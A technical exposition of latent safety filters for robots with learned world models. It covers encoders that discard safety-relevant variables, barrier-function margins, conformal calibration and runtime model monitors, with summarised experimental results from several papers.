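A latent model can predict every next latent correctly and still be useless for safety, because the encoder may have discarded a variable that determines whether the real state is safe. This is a particular problem for *latent safety filters*, which are shields whose abstract states are the latents of a world model.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe the three learned parts of such a filter. An encoder turns a camera image into a latent z, a dynamics model predicts the next latent z′ for each action, and a classifier gives each latent a score, which should be negative if the state is unsafe. One kind of filter then learns a value for each latent and action:

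Q(z, a) = min{score(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

Q is the lowest score still to come if the robot takes action a and then acts as safely as it can. The filter allows the action if Q is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. Unlike the algorithm that solves a safety game, reinforcement learning inside the world model only approximates Q. Another kind of filter looks ahead in the world model, much as AMBS does, and switches to a fallback such as standing still if the predicted chance of failure is too high.

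Either way, the decision depends only on the latent and the proposed action. The *fiber* of a latent is the set of real states that the encoder maps to it. If an action is safe in one state of a fiber and unsafe in another, as in the corridor's cell {6, 7}, the filter must either allow it in both or refuse it in both. A better classifier or threshold cannot change this. A better encoder helps only if the image contains the missing fact.

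### Failures on a real robot

Kim and colleagues tested a case in which colour images barely show the fact that matters for safety, the temperature of a pan of wax. A robot arm holds the pan over a hotplate, and the wax must not get hotter than 72 °C. The arm's normal policy leaves the pan where it is, so the filter has to lift it in time. One filter used only colour images, and another used both colour and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared images always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

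In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but looks burnt in colour images only after it has left. The filter with only colour images learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where the damage never becomes visible. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle out of the zone.

Ordinary accuracy figures understate this problem. In the wax task, a simple classifier on the encoder's output labelled 87% of the colour images and 97% of the infrared images correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label, and found a reduction of 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

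Infrared images can help in training even if the deployed robot has no infrared camera. A third world model received only colour images but was trained to also reconstruct the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter that used both cameras. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the colour images did not show how hot the wax was.

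In a second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or filled with rice, and must not spill more than five grains. The image shows a failure only after it has happened. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

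### A hidden variable that no monitor can detect

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues prove that some encoders make a safety proof impossible, however good the filter is. Their example has two variables, whose rates of change are

x₁′ = u and x₂′ = bx₁ − ax₂.

The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁ and the latent model z′ = u is exact. A state is safe as long as the quantity

h = 1 − x₁ − kx₂

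is at least 0. Suppose a = −1 and k = 0.5, and the controller always chooses u = 0. Two runs start at x₁ = 0:

- If x₂ starts at 0, nothing ever changes and h stays at 1.
- If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ. This drops below 0 after about 3 seconds and keeps falling.

The latent and the action are 0 throughout both runs, so even a monitor that uses their whole history cannot raise an alarm in one run but not the other. Checking the latent model's predictions does not help, because they are correct in both.

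The filter also cannot allow for the worst case, because a safety proof on the latent needs a function φ(z) that is at most h in every reachable state on the fiber, and here h has no lower bound.

The result needs three conditions, and a proof becomes possible if any one of them fails:

- **The variable is hidden.** If x₂ also influenced x₁, with x₁′ = u + cx₂, a monitor could calculate it as (z′ − u)/c. This works poorly when c is small. With c = 0.01, any error in measuring z′ becomes a hundred times larger.
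- **The variable is unstable.** If a is positive, x₂ stays within a limited range as long as x₁ does, and a large enough safety margin covers that range.
- **Its effect on safety is unlimited.** With h = 1 − x₁ − k·tanh(x₂), the hidden variable can lower h by at most k. A filter that keeps x₁ below 1 − k is then safe, although x₂ is still hidden and unstable.

The proof shows that such systems exist, not that trained encoders usually produce them. A plausible example is a pole balanced on a frictionless cart, where an encoder could keep only the pole's angle and rotation speed. The cart's position and speed don't affect how the pole moves, so the latent model can again be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs that started with the same pole angle, one with the cart at rest in the centre and one with it 1.5 metres off-centre and moving. The latents were identical throughout, but the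 carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

For linear systems, an engineer can test for the problem before training a filter by checking whether h depends on any combination of variables that is both hidden from the encoder and growing on its own. Mootz and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no proof on the latent exists if h depends on such a combination, and a finite safety margin is enough if it does not.

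### Two safety margins

When a proof is possible, it has to allow for errors in the latent model and for differences in safety within a fiber. The margin for model errors comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. They use a *barrier function* φ(z), which is positive inside the region where the controller should keep the latent. According to the latent model, the controller ensures that

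φ′ ≥ −αφ

for some fixed rate α. The closer φ is to 0, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

Now suppose that the real latent's rate of change differs from the model's by up to γ, and that φ changes by at most L per unit of latent. The error can then lower φ′ by at most Lγ:

φ′ ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right side is 0, so φ cannot fall any further. Lγ/α is therefore the margin for model error.

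Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated cars that have to stay 4.5 units apart. A disturbance that the model leaves out can push them together at up to 1 unit per second. With α = 2 and L = 1, the margin is 0.5, so the filter must keep them 5 units apart. In a simulation with the worst possible disturbance, the controlled car reached its goal without coming too close to the other.

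The handcrafted encoder in this example keeps the cars' relative position, which is all that safety depends on. In general, the theorem requires that no unsafe real state shares a latent with the protected region, so one unsafe state excludes every state with the same latent. In the two-variable example, every latent represents at least one unsafe state, so no latent remains and the theorem does not apply.

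Mootz and colleagues add a second margin, which measures how much safety varies within a fiber. They choose a reference state on each fiber. The *fiber defect* D(z) is the furthest that h falls below its reference value among the reachable states on the fiber, and D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. Their theorem assumes that φ(z) is never larger than h at the reference state. It then follows in three steps:

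1. The first margin ensures that φ(z) ≥ −Lγ/α.
2. At the reference state, h is at least φ(z).
3. At the real state, h is at most D(z) lower than at the reference state.

Together these give

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

This lower limit is negative, so the theorem does not yet guarantee safety. The engineer has to subtract both margins from the barrier function and check that the controller can still enforce it.

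In the two-variable example, let a = 0.8 and b = 1, keep x₁ at 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier function φ = 1 − z is then 0.5 throughout. Since x₂ never exceeds 0.8, the defect relative to x₂ = 0 is 0.4, and h is never below 0.1. If a is 0.4 instead, the barrier function is still 0.5, but x₂ can approach 1.25 and h falls to about −0.125, which is unsafe.

A small model error is therefore poor evidence that an encoder is suitable for a safety proof. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders to reduce the four cart-pole variables to two. They also trained half of them to keep the cart's position readable from the latent. In this task, h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends.

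| | Ordinary training | With cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders whose estimated margins leave a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The extra requirement made the model error slightly larger, if anything, but nearly eliminated the defect. The table omits one ordinary encoder whose controller let the cart leave the track. The controllers for the other 59 encoders kept it on the track, so the bottom row shows where the theorem could be useful, not which controllers were safe. The defects are estimated from samples of the true state, and the researchers say these estimates do not certify any encoder.

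### Conformal calibration

Both margins are worst cases over real states, so an engineer with only camera images cannot calculate them. *Conformal calibration* needs only labelled examples, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and noted the spill probability that the world model had predicted just before each. They wanted the filter to allow at most 12% of movements that cause a spill, so they set its threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predictions. The filter refused every movement with a prediction at or above that threshold. If a new spill comes from the same source as the 50, its prediction is equally likely to hold any rank among all 51. The filter allows the movement that causes it only if the prediction is among the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/51, or about 12%.

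The argument does not require an accurate model, but a poor one makes the filter conservative. The threshold was 24% for the model with the touch sensor and 2% for the colour-only model. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, each filter allowed a spill 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%.

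#### Exchangeability

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same distribution. A bottle with a wider neck could break the assumption, because it might spill at angles where the old one did not.

The safety filter can also invalidate the calibration. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) point out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that a new threshold changes when the backup policy takes over, and therefore which states the robot visits. Their remedy is to keep the filter fixed, run it from new random starts and recalibrate on the complete runs.

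#### What the average can hide

The 12% is an average over all possible calibration sets. For a single set of 50 spills, a formula that Tabbara and colleagues cite puts the true rate between about 5% and 20% nine times out of ten. A larger calibration set narrows this range.

The error rate is also an average over hazards. Suppose 90 of 100 hazardous actions lead into a wall and 10 into a movable block. A filter that stops every wall hazard but allows two of the block hazards has an error rate of 2% overall but 20% for blocks. If blocks are more common where the robot works than in the calibration data, the overall rate will be higher there.

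Lowering the threshold enough to control the rare hazard can greatly restrict what the system is allowed to do. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) considers robots that infer what nearby people intend to do. Even if the inference fails only in some regions, standard calibration must shrink the permitted region everywhere to reach the required safety level. Hu instead restricts verification and use to regions where the inference should be reliable.

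Finally, the rate applies to each hazardous action and not to a whole run, over which the risks add up. (Adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold during use, limits a long-run average instead.)

### How much an encoder forces a filter to refuse

Calibration can give any latent the same error rate, so the choice of encoder mainly affects which hazards the filter misses and how many safe actions it blocks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three encoder designs in a simulated maze.

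A planner steers a ball through the maze to a goal. In each episode, a block stands in a random place. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if it brings the ball into contact with the block or any wall, either during its five pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards.

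The three designs differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The *planner latent* comes from a world model trained without labels. Only the classifier on top of it uses them.
- The *jointly trained latent* comes from the same kind of world model, but the encoder also has to help predict the labels.
- The *safety latent* comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The planner continues to use the original world model.

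#### The overlap

The fiber defect is not useful for this comparison. If h is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, a single mixed fiber makes the largest defect 1 for any encoder. Mixed fibers are also hard to find in the data, because a neural encoder gives almost every image its own latent. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

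Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse while blocking every recorded hazard. To block them all, the filter must refuse every transition in B and C, but it doesn't need to refuse any others.

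The overlap depends on cell size, ranging from 0% if each transition has its own cell to 100% if one cell holds them all. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but not as a property of a single encoder. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so the share of safe actions it refuses may be lower than the overlap.

#### Results on recorded data

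Mootz and colleagues split 3,000 episodes of random actions between training, calibration and testing, and calibrated each filter to allow 2% of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and action but the block in different places, so the action is safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
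| Hazards allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards allowed | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs with the right decision in both scenes | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |

All three filters are close to the required 2%, but the filter on the planner latent allows 15% of the hazards that exist only because of the block. Its encoder receives the block in every image but discards it. Moving the block changed this latent by about 0.001% of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped little.

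The difference in refusals evidently depends on how easily a small classifier can use a latent, as well as on what the latent contains. The same small classifier refused 56% of safe actions when it received only the ball's position and velocity. The filter on the planner latent refused only 30%, even though that latent has little useful information to add, since it contains practically nothing about the block and the walls never move. A classifier that received the full simulator state, including the block's position, still refused 26%, more than the filter on the safety latent.

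#### Results with the planner

The planner then ran with each filter in 150 episodes. In 109 of them, the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. The reference filter has privileged access to the simulator's full state.

| Filter | Reachable goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full simulator state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
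| Planner latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter on the safety latent performed almost as well as the reference filter without using the simulator's state, although the ball hit walls somewhat more often. The filters on the other two latents blocked so many actions that the ball usually ran out of time.

This experiment used a different classifier for the safety latent, trained together with its encoder. It rejects 19% of safe recorded actions rather than 16%. The 2% guarantee also doesn't cover these runs, because the calibration used random actions and here a planner chose them. All the results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two encoders were each trained only once. The results are good evidence that a world model can discard information about an obstacle that its camera shows, but only weak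 evidence that a separate encoder is the best design elsewhere.

### Planning with calibrated errors

A controller can also use conformal calibration while it plans, instead of filtering a finished plan. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this for robots that act from camera images. At each step, their controller works as follows:

1. It plans a path through the latent space with a learned dynamics model.
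2. It looks up how far the real next latent may be from the predicted one. This limit comes from calibration, with the permitted failure probability divided among the steps.
3. It calculates a tube around the path that contains every path these errors could cause, allowing for the controller's own corrections.
4. It requires the whole tube to lie where a calibrated classifier considers the latent safe, and within the region that the calibration data cover.

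The robot carries out the first action and plans again, which takes between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs without a violation. The second method plans with the same classifier but without a tube, and the third is a latent safety filter that learns Q.

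| Task | With the tube | Without the tube | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% |

Allowing for model errors clearly helped in the two harder tasks. With the tube, the robot also reached its goal safely in 89% to 100% of runs. On real robot arms, Nath and colleagues tested only the basic planner, which has no safety constraints.

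The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. The theorem limits the probability that the real latent leaves the tube, but it doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes. Like the check in SPICE, the tube comes from a linear approximation of a neural network, and the proof leaves out the error of that approximation. The theorem also requires the errors in use to be exchangeable with those in calibration, but in the experiments the calibration data came from the same runs as the training data, where a model's errors tend to be smaller than on new data. For the rope, the researchers set the permitted error at 40%. The theorem therefore guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube if that figure applies to a whole ten-step plan, and nothing if it applies to each step.

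Like the first design in the maze, this encoder belongs to a world model trained without safety labels. But the forbidden region was fixed in each task, so the latent only had to represent the robot and the object it was moving. The experiments therefore do not show what would happen if the encoder discarded an obstacle that can appear anywhere.

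## Detecting at run time that a model is wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the abstraction fits the environment. Engineers cannot prove this in advance, but a running system can test it by comparing each observation with the model. For a handcrafted model, the test is usually whether the model allows the observed transition. A learned model is always slightly wrong, so engineers usually measure its errors and make the shield stricter when they grow.

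### Deriving a monitor from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the test from a model written in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the braking rule. Its *model monitor* checks whether some run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. Checking this directly would mean solving differential equations at every step, so a theorem prover reduces the check to arithmetic in advance and proves that the model allows every transition that passes. The monitor can still raise false alarms by rejecting transitions that the model allows.

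For a car at distance d and speed v with a permitted acceleration a, the model allows the readings d⁺ and v⁺ after t seconds if

v⁺ = v + at, d⁺ = d − vt − ½at² and 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

A car that is 12 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 10 metres per second with a = 4 should be 10.98 metres from it a tenth of a second later. If the obstacle is approaching at 2 metres per second, the sensor gives 10.78 metres instead and the test fails.

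Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so the monitor must tolerate some deviation, and the safety proof must allow for the same deviation. Suppose the monitor tolerates 0.25 metres per step but the proof assumes a stationary obstacle. An obstacle approaching at 2 metres per second then never triggers an alarm, although the proof does not cover it.

Although simpler, monitoring the safety requirement itself would trigger an alarm only when the car crashes. An alarm based on the invariant would also come too late, because a car that has violated the invariant can no longer stop in time.

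Even the model monitor can detect an error too late, because it checks a transition that has already happened. Suppose the obstacle moves 0.2 metres towards the car during that tenth of a second and then stops. When the alarm goes off, the car is 10.78 metres away and needs 10.82 metres to stop. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether any deviation up to a stated bound could take the system out of the invariant by the next decision. With a bound of 0.2 metres, it rejects a = 4 and the car brakes in time. The bound is an assumption about the world, and no guarantee is possible without one.

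### Learning after the model has failed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, combines the model monitor with a learning agent. As long as the last transition fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that the proof permits. Otherwise it may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer one over another. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues also permits every action after a departure from the model, but Fulton and Platzer's method reimposes the restriction as soon as a transition fits again. This does not restore the guarantee, since the car may already be too close to stop.

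They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In one version the environment matched the model, and in the other the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by 2 units in 5% of steps. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Environment | Agent | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows properly |
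|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden jumps | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden jumps | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, even with the jumps, but the monitored agent lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states. An agent that stays so far back can tolerate a small jump, so these results provide little evidence about agents that drive close to the limit.

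In a variant, once an alarm had occurred, the agent was rewarded for returning to states that the model describes. With jumps in half of all steps, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the idea seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but called it "not a particularly principled approach". They recommended finding out why the prediction was wrong and building a new model with a new proof.

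### Keeping several candidate models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare for a wrong model by giving the agent several models before it starts, each with its own safety proof. One might describe an obstacle that stands still, and another an obstacle that moves in a circle. Software can generate such variants by changing the equations, the control rule and the proof together. After each step, the agent discards the models that contradict what it just observed, and it may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model.

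If one of the models is correct, the agent is always safe, because no observation can contradict that model and every permitted action is safe under it. The shield also becomes less conservative as observations rule out wrong models. To speed this up, a second version of the algorithm favours safe actions whose results would differ between the models.

The test was again car following, with the acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor that changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The new method also earned more reward. However, the set of models included the correct one by design.

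A correct model must also cover what may happen later. Seeing a parked car stand still for ten seconds rules out a model in which it is already moving, but not one in which it may drive off at any time, and the set must include the second model. If observations eliminate every model, every action meets the algorithm's condition, "safe under all remaining models", and the agent is as unrestricted as in the 2018 method.

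### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal calibration sets a margin from past errors and assumes that future errors will resemble them. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops this assumption and keeps adjusting the margin during use. For a world model, the method places a ball around each predicted latent and counts a miss when the next observed latent falls outside it.

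The engineer chooses a target miss rate m, such as 20%. The method sets the radius so that a share mₜ of recent errors would exceed it, and updates this share after every step:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + λ(m − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers mₜ by 0.04, which widens the ball, and a hit raises it by 0.01, which narrows it. One miss therefore cancels out four hits.

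This leads to a bound that holds for any sequence of observations. When mₜ reaches 0, the ball includes every possible latent, so the next step cannot be a miss and mₜ rises again. When it exceeds 1, the ball is empty and a miss is certain. So mₜ always stays between −λ and 1 + λ, which is possible only if misses and hits nearly balance. Starting from m₁, the share of misses over T steps differs from m by at most

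(max{m₁, 1 − m₁} + λ) / (λT).

If m₁ is also 0.2, the bound is 17/T. The share of misses is then between 3% and 37% over 100 steps, and it takes 1,700 steps to bring that range within one percentage point of the target.

The bound does not limit the chance of a miss at any particular step. A robot that spends 80 steps crossing an empty room and 20 steps passing a staircase could have all its misses at the staircase. The bound would also hold for a rule that ignored the data and used a ball containing everything on four of every five steps and an empty ball on the fifth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction.

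A larger λ makes the method react faster, but the ball's radius then swings between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès used λ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices with a target miss rate of 10%. Their miss rate stayed close to 10% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed margin failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The delay before the margin adjusts matters more for a robot than for a forecaster, because a few bad predictions may be enough to destroy the robot.

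### Adapting the filter's threshold

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the adaptive conformal update to a latent safety filter that uses a learned safety value Q. When the next latent arrives, the filter recalculates the value of the last action and records how much it had overestimated that value. It raises its threshold according to these overestimates. If the value of the robot's proposed action falls below the threshold, a learned backup policy takes over.

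The table shows how many steps per run had a learned safety value below the required limit. Runs lasted about 600 steps for a simple simulated car and 1,000 for CarGoal, a harder task with movable obstacles. The target miss rate was 20%.

| Task | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
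| Car, random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The simple car reached all its goals with every method. In CarGoal, the robot reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and 1.2 with either filter. With a target of 10%, the low-value steps fell further, to 19.9, but the goals also fell, to 0.8.

The experiment counts low learned values, not collisions, so it measures safety only as the filter estimates it. The theorem likewise guarantees that, in the long run, at most the target share of the robot's own actions leads to a learned value below the threshold, but it does not connect that value to the real state. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not certify the backup policy.

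### Adapting the set of latents

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that a filter can be consistent with itself and still be wrong. Their filter uses the prediction error directly, searching a ball around the predicted latent for the latent with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over. A maximum radius keeps the search away from latents that correspond to nothing real.

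In their first test, a simulated car enters a slippery zone in which it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose at once, the ball widened, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. With each of two other adaptive filters, the car hit the obstacle:

- The filter of Huriot and colleagues recorded no overestimate for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both of the values it compares came from the same wrong model.
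- UNISafe, a filter that measures disagreement among several networks, found hardly any. The networks had all learned from the same data and made the same mistake.

The researchers then tested the filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions, for 480 runs across the filters. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

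In another test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, while the researchers disturbed the timing or delayed the images. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, and the new filter completed the task more often.

The paper's theorem is much weaker than its experimental results. For a run of T steps in the simulated arm task, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 30% + 17/T of steps, which is 47% when T is 100. With the settings for the real arm, the limit is 45% + 17/T, with 75% probability. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the slippery zone and the filter's own interventions can both make them differ. Even a ball that contains the real latent does not ensure safety, because the safety values inside it come from the same world model that the errors have shown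 may be unreliable. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

### A proposal to update the guarantee itself

These filters react to errors without revising any proof. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes estimating a learned abstraction's error separately for different parts of the environment and updating the estimates as the agent collects data. A verifier would then use the current estimates to decide where the model is reliable enough for planning. This would address a weakness of the bounds in his earlier work with Nowé and Pérez, which average the error over the states that one fixed policy visits.

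His example is a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data. The proposal is a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiments yet. Such a verifier would allow a warning before the robot enters the shortcut, whereas a monitor of prediction errors has no observations to compare with the predictions until the robot is there.

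### Errors that appear only in an emergency

Some errors stay hidden until they do harm. On the wet road from the braking example, where B is 4 instead of the assumed 5, the model predicts correctly as long as the car accelerates or coasts. If the car first brakes hard at 10 metres per second with 12 metres left to stop, it slows to 9.6 metres per second after a tenth of a second instead of the predicted 9.5. A precise monitor raises the alarm immediately, but the car is already too close to stop in time.

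A short test of the brakes on an empty road would have revealed the error in time. The second algorithm in Fulton and Platzer can choose such tests by itself if one of the candidate models has weak brakes. Adaptive conformal inference can't, because it only records the errors that occur during whatever actions the robot happens to take.

In the same example, the fallback was braking, which was safe only according to the model that the alarm has just shown to be wrong. The learned backup policies have this problem more severely, because they were trained entirely inside the world model. A fallback is more useful the less it depends on the model. Braking at least slows the car on any road, while a learned manoeuvre around an obstacle may depend on exact predictions of how the car will slide.

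### Errors that leave no trace

Other errors never affect the comparison between prediction and observation:

| Error | What the monitor finds |
|---|---|
| The detector always places the obstacle 1 metre too far away | Nothing, because the distance changes exactly as predicted |
| The labels mark the pit in the corridor as floor | Nothing, because the robot moves into it exactly as predicted |
| The encoder discards a variable that affects safety but not the latent | Nothing, because the latent changes exactly as predicted |

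These monitors all test the transition model, but the errors in the table are in the abstraction map or the labels. Mootz and colleagues proved that, for some encoders, no monitor that sees only the latent and the actions can detect the third error. Ordinary training does not prevent this error either. Mootz and colleagues cite a result that an encoder can be optimal at predicting its own next latent while discarding every unstable part of the system. A low prediction error may therefore mean only that the encoder has discarded whatever was hard to predict.

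Finding such errors requires information from outside the monitored signals. A second sensor can reveal the detector's constant offset, and an engineer who inspects the corridor can correct the label. To find the encoder's error, engineers must suspect that the missing variable matters and then measure it, at least during testing.
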